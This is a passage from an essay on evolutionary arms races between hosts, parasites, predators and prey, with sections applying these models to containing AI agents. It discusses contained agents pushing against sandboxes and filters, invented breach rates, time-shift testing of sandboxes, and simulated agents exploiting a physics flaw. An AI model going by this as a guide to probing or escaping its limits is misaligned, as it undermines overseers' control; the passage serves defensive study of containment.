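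A change over time gives stronger evidence. At Wicken Fen, the main study site, cuckoos declined, and the share of warbler nests they used fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests at which warblers rejected model eggs unlike their own fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies reports calculations that this was too quick for genetic change. The warblers were probably adjusting their behaviour to the number of cuckoos around, so their defence weakened because attacks had become rare.

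The experiments also show that cuckoos and hosts have each evolved in response to the other. Birds that cuckoos cannot use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks seeds, seldom reject odd eggs. Cuckoos lay eggs that resemble the host's mainly when the host is good at spotting strange ones. They also lay in the afternoon, and in the experiments reed warblers were more likely to reject an egg that appeared at dawn.

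Yet the contest has turned out very differently with different hosts. Reed warblers reject many eggs that don't look like their own, and the cuckoos that target them have evolved similar eggs. Davies suggests that this can be a stable end point, since accepting a good imitation may be the best a host can do. Cuckoos may instead switch to another species once a host becomes good at rejecting their eggs. The dunnock, another common host in Britain, doesn't reject cuckoo eggs at all, although its own are plain blue and the cuckoo's are pale brown with spots. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race* describes an even more obvious mismatch between African bulbuls and the Jacobin cuckoo. The cuckoo's egg is white and twice the size of the bulbuls' speckled ones. It appears in about one nest in five, but the bulbuls raise the chick anyway.

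Rarity doesn't explain these last two cases well. Cuckoos use dunnock nests about as often as the nests of hosts that do reject, and an egg that looks so different should be easy to remove without mistakes. One explanation is that the dunnock would do better to reject but hasn't yet evolved to. Consistent with this, among the hosts of cowbirds, American birds that also lay in other birds' nests, species with a long history of parasitism reject more than new hosts do. The other explanation is that acceptance is already the best response. For some hosts, rejection does more harm than good, and in Australia a long breeding season makes losing one brood less serious. Davies thinks the variety among hosts probably reflects both. A defender that fails to respond may therefore be about to catch up, or may never do so, and we can't tell which from its present behaviour alone.

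Hosts may also fail to reject cuckoo chicks partly because they rarely encounter them. Suppose cuckoos lay in 20 per cent of nests and the hosts remove three quarters of the cuckoo eggs. Only 5 per cent of nests will contain a cuckoo chick, so recognising one would help a quarter as often as it would if hosts accepted every egg. A good first defence can take away the pressure to develop a second. This is probably not the whole reason, because hosts that accept every egg, such as the dunnock, also raise the chicks.

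### Does the faster side win?

Pressure is only part of what determines how quickly a lineage adapts. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) separates four influences. Shorter generations give selection more rounds to act. A higher mutation rate supplies new types sooner. Stronger selection makes a better type spread more reliably, and the life-dinner principle concerns this influence. A larger population produces more mutations in total, and chance has less effect on which survive.

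In a simple contest between two populations, each has two possible types. If everyone in the first population is type A and everyone in the second is type C, the first is winning. Then type D appears in the second population. It spreads because it beats A, and the second population is now winning. The first needs a new type, B, which beats D but loses to C. C then returns in the second population, A returns in the first, and the cycle repeats.

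In this contest, the faster side spends less time losing. Suppose the first population needs 10 years to answer each change in the second, and the second needs 30 years to answer each change in the first. The first population then loses for 10 years, wins for 30, loses for 10 again, and is ahead three quarters of the time. Neither population improves in any lasting way. The mathematics gives much the same answer when mutations are rare and the populations are otherwise equal. If useful mutations arrive r times as fast in one population as in the other, the ratio of time it spends winning to time it spends losing is

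(1 + γr)/(γ + r)

where γ measures how reliably selection picks the better type. When selection is very reliable, this is close to r, and in the example r would be 3. When selection is so weak that γ is close to 1, the ratio is also close to 1, and a faster supply of mutations brings almost no advantage.

Veller and colleagues also simulated the contest with mutations more common. After 50,000 generations, the slower-evolving population did worse, whichever of the four influences made it slow. After 50 generations, generation time, selection and population size already mattered, but mutation rate didn't, because the early results depended on the types present at the start. They conclude that evolving faster helps, by whatever means, when one side's gain is the other's loss.

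That conclusion applies when everything else is equal. In McLean and colleagues' second model, other things were not equal, and the species with the shorter generations was sometimes behind. Rabbits may have shorter generations than foxes and still adapt to foxes more slowly than foxes adapt to them if foxes kill few rabbits.

Speed is usually an advantage, but cooperation is a well-known exception. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, modelled species that benefit each other and found that the slower one was likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Suppose both partners do well under either of two arrangements, but each does better under a different one. The faster species adapts to its partner first, so it tends to accept the arrangement that favours the slower one, much as a negotiator might give way to someone who cannot make concessions.

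The Red King effect doesn't always hold, even among partners. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) found in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that faster evolution can be better when each interaction involves several individuals instead of two. Veller and colleagues found that the advantage could reverse between the short run and the long run, and that long-run differences came from selection strength and population size, while generation time and mutation rate had little or no effect. The Red King effect also requires an outcome that both sides prefer to no agreement, so it doesn't help a slow defender against an attacker whose every success is the defender's loss.

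A species can also adapt without genetic change. Queller and Strassmann (2018) point out in their review, *Evolutionary Conflict*, that people have largely defeated their predators with guns, traps and poisons, which spread by learning far faster than any predator could evolve. Germs and insect pests have been harder to beat because they breed quickly enough to evolve resistance to drugs and pesticides. The vertebrate immune system also helps make up for slow breeding by adjusting to particular germs within one lifetime and remembering them. Conflict can also make a lineage adapt faster. In one experiment the review describes, bacteria evolved a higher mutation rate when they lived with a virus that attacks them.

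### Why an advantage may shrink as it grows

If speed and pressure both help, a lineage with enough of either might be expected to win completely. Scott and Queller (2019), in *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model*, found that in their model it doesn't. They adapted an old model by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, in which a population moves towards its best possible trait value through a series of random mutations. In their version, two lineages share control of one outcome, such as the chance that a germ infects its host. The germ does best if that chance is high and the host does best if it is low. Each side's fitness falls away from its own optimum:

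w = exp(−ω(o − z)²)

Here z is the current outcome, o is the best outcome for this side, and ω sets how steeply fitness falls as z moves away from o, which is the strength of selection. The computer draws a random mutation for one side, and the mutation may spread if it moves z closer to that side's o. Then the computer does the same for the other side. Scott and Queller ran this for thousands of rounds, a thousand times for each setting.

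The outcome moved back and forth without settling on any one value. They call this a Sisyphean arms race, after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill for ever. To see who was winning, they compared the fitness each side had lost by being away from its optimum:

Power of side 1 = 1 − L₁/(L₁ + L₂)

If side 1 has lost 10 per cent of its possible fitness and side 2 has lost 30 per cent, side 1's power is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the two sides are level.

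Stronger selection and a larger supply of mutations each gave a side more power. But each further increase helped less than the one before, and no side ever won completely. A side that already had one advantage usually gained less from a second.

This happens because a side at distance D from its optimum benefits from any mutation in the right direction that is smaller than 2D, while a larger one would overshoot and leave it worse off than before. For example, a leading side 0.1 away can use only mutations smaller than 0.2, while a losing side 1.0 away can use mutations of up to 2.0. The leader therefore has the fewest useful mutations available when the loser has the most. This also explains why large mutations usually helped the side that had them, but very large ones made that side overshoot so often that it could end up losing.

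This seems to contradict the newts and the table of running speeds, where a side that falls far behind stops responding. The models rest on different assumptions about the loser. In Scott and Queller's equation, a mutation of a given size becomes more valuable the further a side is from its optimum, so falling behind increases the pressure to catch up. In McLean and colleagues' model, prey that are far too slow gain almost nothing from being slightly faster. Each can be true of different contests. A losing side recovers if it still has improvements to make and small ones bring some benefit straight away. The gap can last if the losing side would need one very large improvement before seeing any benefit, as the newts probably would. Because Scott and Queller left extinction out of their model, their results are weak evidence that a losing side will survive, and better evidence about what happens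 if it does.

### Pressure and speed in a containment scheme

The pressure on a contained AI agent depends on what it loses when an attempt fails. If it can try again, a single failure puts little pressure on it, but if it cannot finish its tasks without getting past a limit, the failures add up, as missed meals do for a predator. The pressure on the defenders depends on how much a breach harms the people who can change the defence. A breach that mainly harms outsiders may lead to few improvements, however serious it is. It also depends on how often the defenders meet a real attempt. An agent may run into its limits every time it works, while the team responsible for them may see a real attempt once in many thousands of runs and deal with false alarms every day. That gives the team the same reason to relax that the reed warblers had, although it can stage its own attempts to stay alert, much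 as the stuffed cuckoo put the warblers on guard. How quickly each side responds to the other's changes matters too. If more capable agents arrive every few months and the defence takes a year to catch up with each, the defenders will spend most of their time behind.

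## Find out what form the contest takes

Speed and pressure help a side get ahead, but what counts as ahead depends on what decides each encounter. A weevil with a longer rostrum can drill through every wall that one with a shorter rostrum can, but a cuckoo's egg that passes for a reed warbler's may stand out in another bird's nest.

The weevil and the camellia are in an exceeding contest, which goes to the side with more of some quantity. The cuckoo and the warbler are in a matching contest, in which the attacker succeeds by fitting the defender's particular type, as a key fits a lock. To see the difference in numbers, let a be the attacker's trait and d the defender's, and suppose that the attacker's chance of success is

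1/(1 + e^(−(a − d))) in an exceeding contest, and

e^(−(a − d)²) in a matching contest.

If the defender's trait is 5, the chances are:

| Attacker's trait | Exceeding contest | Matching contest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 2% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 88% | 2% |

In the exceeding contest, the attacker and the defender each always gain by increasing their own trait. In the matching contest, an attacker that increases its trait from 5 to 7 can lose almost everything because it no longer matches the defender. The defender can escape by increasing or decreasing its trait, and the attacker has to follow.

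Containment involves both exceeding and matching contests. An agent's search for weaknesses in a sandbox is close to an exceeding contest, because a more capable agent will usually find whatever a less capable one would. Getting past a filter that blocks a list of known behaviours is closer to a matching contest, because the result depends on whether the agent's behaviour is on the list.

### Who can infect whom

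Geneticists have exact versions of both contests for hosts and parasites. The gene-for-gene model comes from research on crop plants and their diseases. As *The genetics of infectious disease susceptibility* explains, the host resists by recognising a substance that the parasite makes. A parasite with a changed version of the corresponding gene escapes recognition. With two such pairs of genes, A and B, there are four types of host and four types of parasite:

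| | Host with no defence | Host with defence A | Host with defence B | Host with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parasite with no counter** | Infects | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Parasite with counter to A** | Infects | Infects | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Parasite with counter to B** | Infects | Blocked | Infects | Blocked |
| **Parasite with both counters** | Infects | Infects | Infects | Infects |

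The matching-alleles model comes from research on how invertebrates tell their own tissue from foreign tissue. (Alleles are different versions of the same gene.) A parasite escapes the host's immune system only if it matches the host's type exactly:

| | Host type 1 | Host type 2 | Host type 3 | Host type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parasite type 1** | Infects | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Parasite type 2** | Blocked | Infects | Blocked | Blocked |
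| **Parasite type 3** | Blocked | Blocked | Infects | Blocked |
| **Parasite type 4** | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Infects |

Under gene-for-gene rules, the parasite with both counters can infect every host. If the counters have no drawbacks, it takes over and the contest ends. Under matching rules, no parasite can infect every host, and how well a parasite type does depends on which hosts are common. Suppose that 70 per cent of hosts are type 1 and each of the other three types makes up 10 per cent. Parasite type 1 can then infect seven hosts in ten, so it multiplies. Type 1 hosts suffer most and become rarer, while another host type, say type 3, becomes common. Parasite type 3 now has the advantage and multiplies in turn. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection: a type does better when it is rare. It can keep both sides changing for ever without making either one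 stronger.

Plant pathologists and invertebrate zoologists disagreed about whether the gene-for-gene model or the matching model was right. Agrawal and Lively (2002), in *Infection genetics*, treated the two as ends of a scale. Halfway along it, a parasite with one counter can still infect a host with no defence, but only half as well as it infects the host it matches exactly. They simulated 5,000 generations at many points on the scale. When neither defences nor counters reduced fitness, the pure gene-for-gene contest settled, but even a small step towards matching produced cycles. At the halfway point, the swings were slightly larger than under pure matching.

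Pure gene-for-gene contests also cycled if defences and counters both reduced the fitness of the organisms carrying them. Hosts lose resistance once it stops protecting them, parasites then lose the counters they no longer need, and both traits later return, much as toxin and resistance might in newts and snakes. These cycles took about twice as long as those under pure matching.

The type of contest is therefore only a rough guide to how it will develop. Engelstadter (2015) found that when a single host gene decided infection, only versions of the matching-alleles model cycled indefinitely, but when two genes did, many models that fit neither type also cycled. The types can also be hard to tell apart. Agrawal and Lively cite work by Steven Frank showing that one form of matching contest can produce results that researchers would read as gene-for-gene.

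### Three forms of Red Queen dynamics

Brockhurst and colleagues divide continuing coevolution between enemies into three forms, which differ in what decides each encounter and in how many genes or traits are involved.

| Form | What decides success | Genes | What changes | What biologists should observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | Matching | A few with large effects | Common types become rare and rare types common | Many types side by side in one population |
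| Escalatory | Exceeding | Many with small effects | Both sides' traits increase | Places that differ in how far both traits have risen |
| Chase | Matching in many dimensions | Many with small effects | The defender moves to something new and the attacker follows | Little variety within a population, but different traits in different places |

In the fluctuating form, parasites should usually infect local hosts better than hosts from elsewhere, because they have been adapting to whichever host types are common locally. Biologists have found this in many hosts and parasites. Researchers have also seen in the wild that parasites tend to do the most damage to whichever host type is common.

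In the escalatory form, new and stronger types repeatedly replace old ones, as with the camellias and weevils or the newts and garter snakes.

The chase also consists of repeated replacements, but the direction can change each time. Crossbills are finches that pull seeds out of pine cones, and a bird does best if its bill suits the shape of the local cones. Trees can escape by evolving different cones in any of several ways, and the birds' bills then have to evolve to match. Two populations that start out the same may therefore end up with different cones and different bills, without either being more advanced.

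The forms often occur together. In an experiment with nematode worms and a bacterial parasite, some of the worms' genes showed fluctuating selection while others changed in one direction. Comparisons between large regions suggest that wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it have escalated, but within one population they seem to fluctuate from year to year. The form also depends on the surroundings. One bacterium and its virus escalated in a nutrient-rich liquid but fluctuated in soil. So if agents have tested a sandbox only in a laboratory, the contest may take a different form once people use it.

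### Which assumptions lead to cycles, escalation or a stable state

Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, surveyed 219 theoretical papers published since the 1950s to find out why models of the same process disagree. The two assumptions that mattered most were who can infect whom and whether population sizes can change.

| Assumption in the model | Usual effect |
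|---|---|
| Each parasite must match its host closely | Rapid fluctuation |
| Some parasites can infect a wider range of hosts than others | A stable state, or slower cycles |
| Each extra gain costs more than the last | One stable type on each side |
| Costs rise roughly in line with gains | Several types that coexist |
| Population sizes change | Smaller or fewer cycles, and more stable mixtures of types |
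| Time moves in steps | Cycles that last instead of dying away |
| Hosts and parasites meet mainly near neighbours | More fluctuation, more resistant hosts and less infective parasites |

Escalation is missing from the right-hand column because it is usually a temporary phase. It ends when its drawbacks become too great or it reaches physical limits, and the contest then either settles or begins to fluctuate.

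Changing population sizes calm the contest. As resistance spreads among hosts, parasites become scarcer, so further resistance is less useful. The remaining parasites are under more pressure to overcome resistance, but there are fewer of them to produce the necessary mutation. The 101 models that held both populations constant leave out these effects, while 84 models let the numbers vary.

Whether a contest settles can depend on whether time moves in steps. Suppose one side corrects any departure from balance at a rate of 2.2 times the departure per month. If it corrects continuously, the departure shrinks smoothly to zero. If it makes one correction a month, based on the departure at the start of that month, a departure of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. Each correction overshoots by more than the one before. Buckingham and Ashby warn that some published cycles may result only from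 the use of steps. But steps are the realistic assumption for a containment team that revises its limits at fixed intervals, and large, infrequent revisions could produce swings that smaller, more frequent ones would not.

Chance can end a cycle by eliminating a rare type, or it can keep pushing a contest away from a balance it would otherwise reach.

The number of papers on each kind of contest is weak evidence of how common it is in nature. Close matching appeared 116 times in the survey and a varying range of hosts 85 times, while only 13 entries covered parasites that are better or worse against every host. (Some papers count more than once.) Many theorists chose matching to find out whether the cycles it produces could explain the evolution of sex. Buckingham and Ashby note that biologists still don't know how well either standard model describes real infections beyond a few examples.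 Someone still has to find out which assumptions hold, though the survey is a good guide to what follows from each.

### The time-shift test

One way to find out is to observe the contest itself. Since the attacker's success rate can stay steady while both sides change, a time-shift test pits each side against opponents from other times. It works as follows:

1. Store samples of both sides at regular intervals. Researchers can freeze bacteria and viruses, and some plants and animals leave seeds or eggs that survive for decades.
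2. Take defenders from one date and expose them to attackers from an earlier date, from the same date and from a later one.
3. Record how often the attackers succeed in each pairing.
4. Repeat this with defenders from other dates, so that one unusual sample doesn't decide the result.
5. Do the reverse, exposing attackers from one date to earlier, contemporary and later defenders.

If the contest is escalating, later attackers do better than earlier ones against the same defenders, and the trend continues however far apart the dates are. If it is fluctuating, attackers do best against defenders from around their own time or slightly before it, and worse against those from further away in either direction. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015) point out in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* that showing both sides are adapting also requires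 the reverse test, which compares earlier and later defenders against the same attackers.

### Escalation in bacteria and their viruses

Early laboratory contests between bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, were short. In one cycle of such a contest, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, most contests lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. Each contest stopped when a type of bacterium appeared that the phages could not overcome.

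In 2002 Buckling and Rainey reported an arms race that kept going. They began with a single type of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a single type of phage. At regular intervals they transferred part of each culture to fresh growth medium and froze samples. When they later combined samples from different times, phages from two transfers later (about 14 bacterial generations) infected more of the bacteria than phages from the same time did, and phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer. The bacteria were most resistant to the original phages.

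Two transfers would be too short an interval to rule out fluctuation, but Buckling and Rainey also compared samples tens of transfers apart. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues write in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* that those results fit an arms race too. Later work with the same bacterium and phage found that the escalation eventually gave way to fluctuation, as resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness.

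### Fluctuation in a Belgian pond

*Pasteuria ramosa* is a bacterium that sterilises and then kills the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a tiny crustacean. Water flea eggs and the bacterium's spores can both lie dormant in mud for decades. *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic* describes their contest as one of matching alleles, because each line of water fleas is either completely susceptible or completely resistant to a given strain of the bacterium.

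In 2007 Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues used this to run a time-shift test on a wild population, reported in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*. They took two cores of mud from a shallow pond at Heverlee in Belgium and cut them into slices two centimetres thick, each covering about two to four years. The deepest slice was up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the eggs in each slice and recovered parasites by exposing other water fleas to the mud. Then they exposed the hatched fleas to parasites from the slice below, the same slice and the slice above, and after about three and a half weeks checked which were infected.

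| Parasites | Average share of water fleas infected |
|---|---|
| From the slice below (past) | 55% |
| From the same slice | 65% |
| From the slice above (future) | 57% |

The future parasites were barely more infective than the past ones, though an arms race should have made them the most infective. The parasites seem to have adapted to whichever types of water flea were common, then lost that advantage as other types took over.

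The differences are fairly small, and the evidence is stronger in one core than in the other. In the first core, the team had three parasite samples from each slice. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in six of the seven slices where the team could compare them, and better than future ones in all seven. In the second core, the team had only one parasite sample per slice. Contemporary parasites did better in four of six slices in each comparison, and the overall effect of the time shift was not statistically significant. An earlier study of water fleas at another site, using a gap of one year, found no evidence of coevolution.

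Infectivity showed no overall trend during the period, but newer parasites produced more spores and reduced the fertility of infected water fleas more than older ones did. A containment team that recorded only its breach rate would miss a similar increase in the harm done by each breach.

### Why a short series can mislead

The two studies used different gaps between samples, and that alone can change the result. Gandon and colleagues, whose team included both Buckling and Decaestecker, showed this with a simple model of fluctuation. There are two types of host and two matching types of parasite. The share of hosts that belong to the first type rises and falls like a wave, and the share of parasites that can infect that type follows with a delay:

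h(t) = ½ + A sin(Bt)

p(t) = ½ + A′ sin(Bt − C)

Here A and A′ are the sizes of the swings, B sets how fast they happen, and C sets how far the parasites lag behind. If the parasites come from D years after the hosts, the average share of encounters that end in infection is

W = ½ + AA′ cos(C − BD)

This leaves out a factor for the number of generations mixed together in each sample. Now suppose that a full cycle takes 12 years, the parasites lag one year behind, and each type's share swings between 10 and 90 per cent. The same contest gives these results:

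| Gap between samples | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% | 64% | 66% | Escalation |
| 6 years | 36% | 64% | 36% | Fluctuation |
| 12 years | 64% | 64% | 64% | No change |

With a gap of one year, the future parasites do best because they have just caught up with the hosts, and after 12 years the cycle is back where it started. Contemporary parasites do best only if the gap is more than twice the lag and less than a full cycle minus twice the lag, here between two and ten years.

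The lag must also be less than a quarter of the cycle, or contemporary parasites never infect better than both past and future ones. Gandon and colleagues therefore conclude that the pond parasites follow their hosts closely and can probably adapt faster than the hosts can. In their simpler model, the gap between samples determines which parasites infect best, and mixing generations of water fleas in a sample only lowers the peaks. This revises part of the original explanation by Decaestecker and colleagues, who had found in simulations that parasites from the near future should infect best, and thought that the peak had moved to contemporary parasites because each slice of mud mixed 10 to 20 generations.

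Bacteria and phages living on horse chestnut leaves pose the same problem in the wild. Penczykowski and colleagues report that the bacteria were most resistant to phages from a month earlier and least resistant to phages from a month later, which looks like an arms race. But phages that were good at infecting bacteria from a month or two earlier were worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier, which suggests fluctuation.

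Something similar can happen inside one patient. Gandon and colleagues describe a person with chronic hepatitis C who gave blood samples over 14 years. Antibodies from 1990 could not neutralise the patient's virus from that year or from 1977. Antibodies from a year later could neutralise the 1990 virus, so the immune system had caught up with a recent version, but they still could not neutralise the 1977 virus.

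### A time-shift test for containment

A containment team could use the same method if it kept old versions of both its defences and its agents. Suppose that it stores the sandbox it used in one year and tests it with agents from the year before, the same year and the year after. It doesn't have to predict the future agents, because it can wait a year and bring the old sandbox back. Two possible sets of breach rates, both invented, are:

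| Past agents | Agents from the same year | Future agents | Indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 60% | Escalation |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | Fluctuation |

If three successive generations of agents breach the same sandbox in 5, 20 and 60 per cent of attempts, agents are getting better at overcoming it, and the team will have to replace or strengthen it. If the rates are 10, 40 and 10 per cent, the second generation happened to be suited to exploiting the sandbox's weaknesses, and the third is not. The sandbox would still stop 90 per cent of attempts by the newest agents, so it may be worth keeping in reserve.

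Neither result is enough by itself. The rise from 5 to 60 per cent could be part of a long cycle, so the team should also test much older agents. If agents from five years earlier got out 45 per cent of the time, escalation would look doubtful.

Testing successive AI models against one fixed set of limits is only half of the test. The team also needs to test one agent against several generations of sandbox. If the agent gets out of last year's sandbox 60 per cent of the time, this year's 20 per cent and next year's 5 per cent, the defences are improving as well. If it gets out of all three 20 per cent of the time, only the agents have changed, and there is no arms race.

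Even then, newer agents might do better because they are more capable at everything. Koskella's work on the chestnut phages suggests a way to check. Koskella tested the phages on bacteria from their own tree and from other trees, and found that their advantage over bacteria from the recent past was largely confined to their own tree. A containment team could likewise test its agents on a sandbox built by someone else. If newer agents improve as much there, their success probably comes from general ability. If they improve only against the team's own sandbox, they have probably adapted to it.

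### Digital Red Queen

Software makes such tests easier, because researchers can store every version exactly. In the 1984 programming game Core War, small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. The last one running wins. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a large language model wrote and modified warriors, and another program kept the best of them. In each round, the new warrior had to do well against the champions of earlier rounds.

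For comparison, they first developed each warrior against a single fixed opponent, drawn from 294 warriors designed by people. At least one of the resulting specialists beat or tied with 96 per cent of those opponents. But a single specialist beat or tied with only 28 per cent on average, because it was adapted to the one opponent it had met. This is close to a matching contest, in which success against one type of opponent does little to predict success against another.

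When the opponents changed from round to round, the warriors became more general. Kumar and colleagues ran the process from 96 starting points and tested the warriors against 317 human designs that hadn't been part of their development. On average, later warriors beat or tied with more of those designs, and one of the best beat 80 per cent of them.

The number of earlier champions each new warrior had to face affected the form of the contest. When it faced only the latest one, the champions often formed loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When it faced ten earlier champions, the number of loops fell by 77 per cent. A warrior that only has to beat the latest opponent can lose the ability to beat older ones, and an old strategy then becomes useful again. By the same reasoning, a containment team that tests each new defence only against the latest agent may reopen a gap it had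 closed years before.

The race slowed but did not stop. Within each run, the warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Their behaviour also became more similar across separate runs, though their code stayed just as varied. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, the company's summary of its study with MIT, compares this convergence to birds and bats evolving wings separately. The convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

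Part of the slowdown came from the design, because each new opponent joined a larger set and so changed the task less than the one before. This doesn't explain why separate runs became more alike, which Kumar and colleagues had not expected. Because the older warriors never adapted in reply, the study is better evidence about how a varied set of past opponents produces general ability than about how a race ends when both sides keep learning.

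### Hide-and-seek

In an older experiment, both sides did learn. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Hiders scored a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' score was the reverse. The play area contained walls, movable boxes and ramps, and agents could lock objects in place so the other team could not move them. The hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game to prepare. The scoring did not reward using objects.

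The contest went through six phases:

| Games played, approximately | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| At the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

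The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps, which seemed to be the seekers' only way in. For about 270 million games, they would have appeared to be right. The seekers then restarted the contest by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics that let an agent push itself along while standing on a box.

The sequence has features of all three forms. The hiders' defences accumulated, as in escalation, but the seekers responded each time with a new kind of behaviour, as in a chase. Fewer phases appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, so a contest that stops in a simple test environment may continue in a richer one.

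The last defence, locking every box, did not make the hiders safe again either. It works if they finish in time, but teams of one or two often could not, and the hiders' average score kept falling after they had learned it.

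## Work out what further escalation costs

In hide-and-seek, locking every box took time that the hiders also needed to build a shelter. Biologists describe similar trade-offs, in which a gain in one trait brings a loss in another. Garter snakes with highly resistant sodium channels tend to crawl more slowly, and a camellia cannot use the material in its thick fruit walls for anything else.

Trade-offs are the most common known reason that escalation slows. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review of more than fifty studies, identifies growing trade-offs as the main reason arms races between bacteria and phages fade. Part of the reason is that the benefit of further defence shrinks. A fruit wall that already stops 95 per cent of weevils can stop at most another 5 per cent, however thick it gets, but the tree still has to grow every extra millimetre. If the weevils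 get better at piercing the wall, extra thickness becomes more useful again. Whether the tree should then respond in full, in part or not at all depends on how quickly the burden of a thicker wall grows.

### Two cost curves

An invented contest shows why the shape of the cost curve matters. Let d be the level of defence and a the level of attack, and suppose that as long as d is at least as large as a, the chance of a breach is

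p = e^(−(d − a))

The defender loses 100 if a breach occurs. With this formula, adding a small amount of defence reduces the expected loss at a rate of 100p per unit. The defender should keep adding defence until that saving equals the cost of the next unit, which happens when p equals that cost divided by 100.

If every unit of defence costs 11, the best breach probability p for the defender is always 0.11. When the attack rises by one unit, the defender adds one unit of defence to keep p at that level.

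Now suppose that the total cost of defence is 2.5d². The first unit costs 2.5, the second 7.5 and the third 12.5. At level d, further defence costs 5d per unit, so the best breach probability p is 0.05d, which rises with the level of defence. With no attack, the defender chooses almost the same level as before, about 2.2. But when the attack rises to 1, the defender raises defence only to 2.9, and the breach probability rises to about 0.15.

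| Attack | Defence at 11 per unit | Breach probability | Total cost | Defence at 2.5d² | Breach probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 35 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 23 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.11 | 46 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 36 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.11 | 57 | 3.7 | 0.18 | 52 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.11 | 68 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 73 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 0.11 | 79 | 5.3 | 0.27 | 97 |

The total cost is the cost of the defence plus the expected loss from breaches. When defence costs 11 per unit, the breach probability looks stable, but the total rises by 11 with every step. When the attack reaches about 5.9, the total reaches 100, which is the cost of having no defence and being sure to suffer a breach. On the steeper curve this happens at about 4.1. Beyond that point the defender does better to give up, so the contest can end suddenly even though it had been getting worse slowly.

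Escalation often becomes more burdensome in this way because the least burdensome defences come first. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can become resistant to the phage T7 by losing any one of nine genes that help build the sugary molecules on its surface. In *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution*, Perry, Barrick and Bohannan (2015) grew the bacterium with T3, a close relative of T7, in seven separate vessels. In all seven, the first resistant bacteria they sequenced had mutations in the same gene. Losing any of the other eight genes would have shortened the surface molecules more, and earlier work had found that shorter molecules slow the bacteria's growth more.

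### When defence costs too much

Buckling and Rainey began the best-known long laboratory contest, between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage. It looked like an open-ended arms race until Hall, Scanlan and colleagues followed the same pair for longer in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011). They ran time-shift tests and tracked changes in the gene for the phage's tail fibre, which is involved in infection.

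For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, the bacteria resisted more and more types of phage, and the phages infected more and more types of bacteria. This broadening then slowed and stopped, although types with different specialities kept becoming more or less common.

Hall and colleagues attribute the change to rising fitness costs on both sides. Many resistance mutations alter molecules on the bacterium's surface that have other functions, and *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes the resulting loss of fitness as high. The costs to phages are less well understood, although phages that infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly.

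The two sides could also have stopped because they had run out of useful mutations. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) gives a good reason to doubt this. Some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage, and phages that infected every bacterium, but these stronger types did not take over.

If the burden of resistance stopped the race, reducing that burden should help to keep it going. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* by varying the food supply. They grew the same bacterium and phage in six tubes of rich medium and six with a tenth of the nutrients. Every two days they moved 1 per cent of each culture to fresh medium, twelve times in all. They then took 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each of six dates and tested every phage against every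 bacterium from the same tube, making 14,400 pairings per tube.

In an arms race, later phages should infect earlier bacteria better. They did in five of the six rich tubes but only two of the six poor ones. In three of the poor tubes, resistance and infectivity changed significantly over time but in no consistent direction. Bacteria with wide resistance evolved readily there too, but types with narrower resistance often replaced them.

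The counts alone are modest evidence. If nutrients made no difference and seven of the twelve tubes escalated anyway, at least five of the seven would be rich ones about one time in eight. The mathematical model that Lopez Pascua and colleagues built makes the result more convincing, because it produces the same shift. In the model, wider resistance lowers the host's birth rate, and wider infectivity makes a parasite less likely to infect any particular host. As resistance gets cheaper, the outcome changes as follows:

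| Cost of wider resistance | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|
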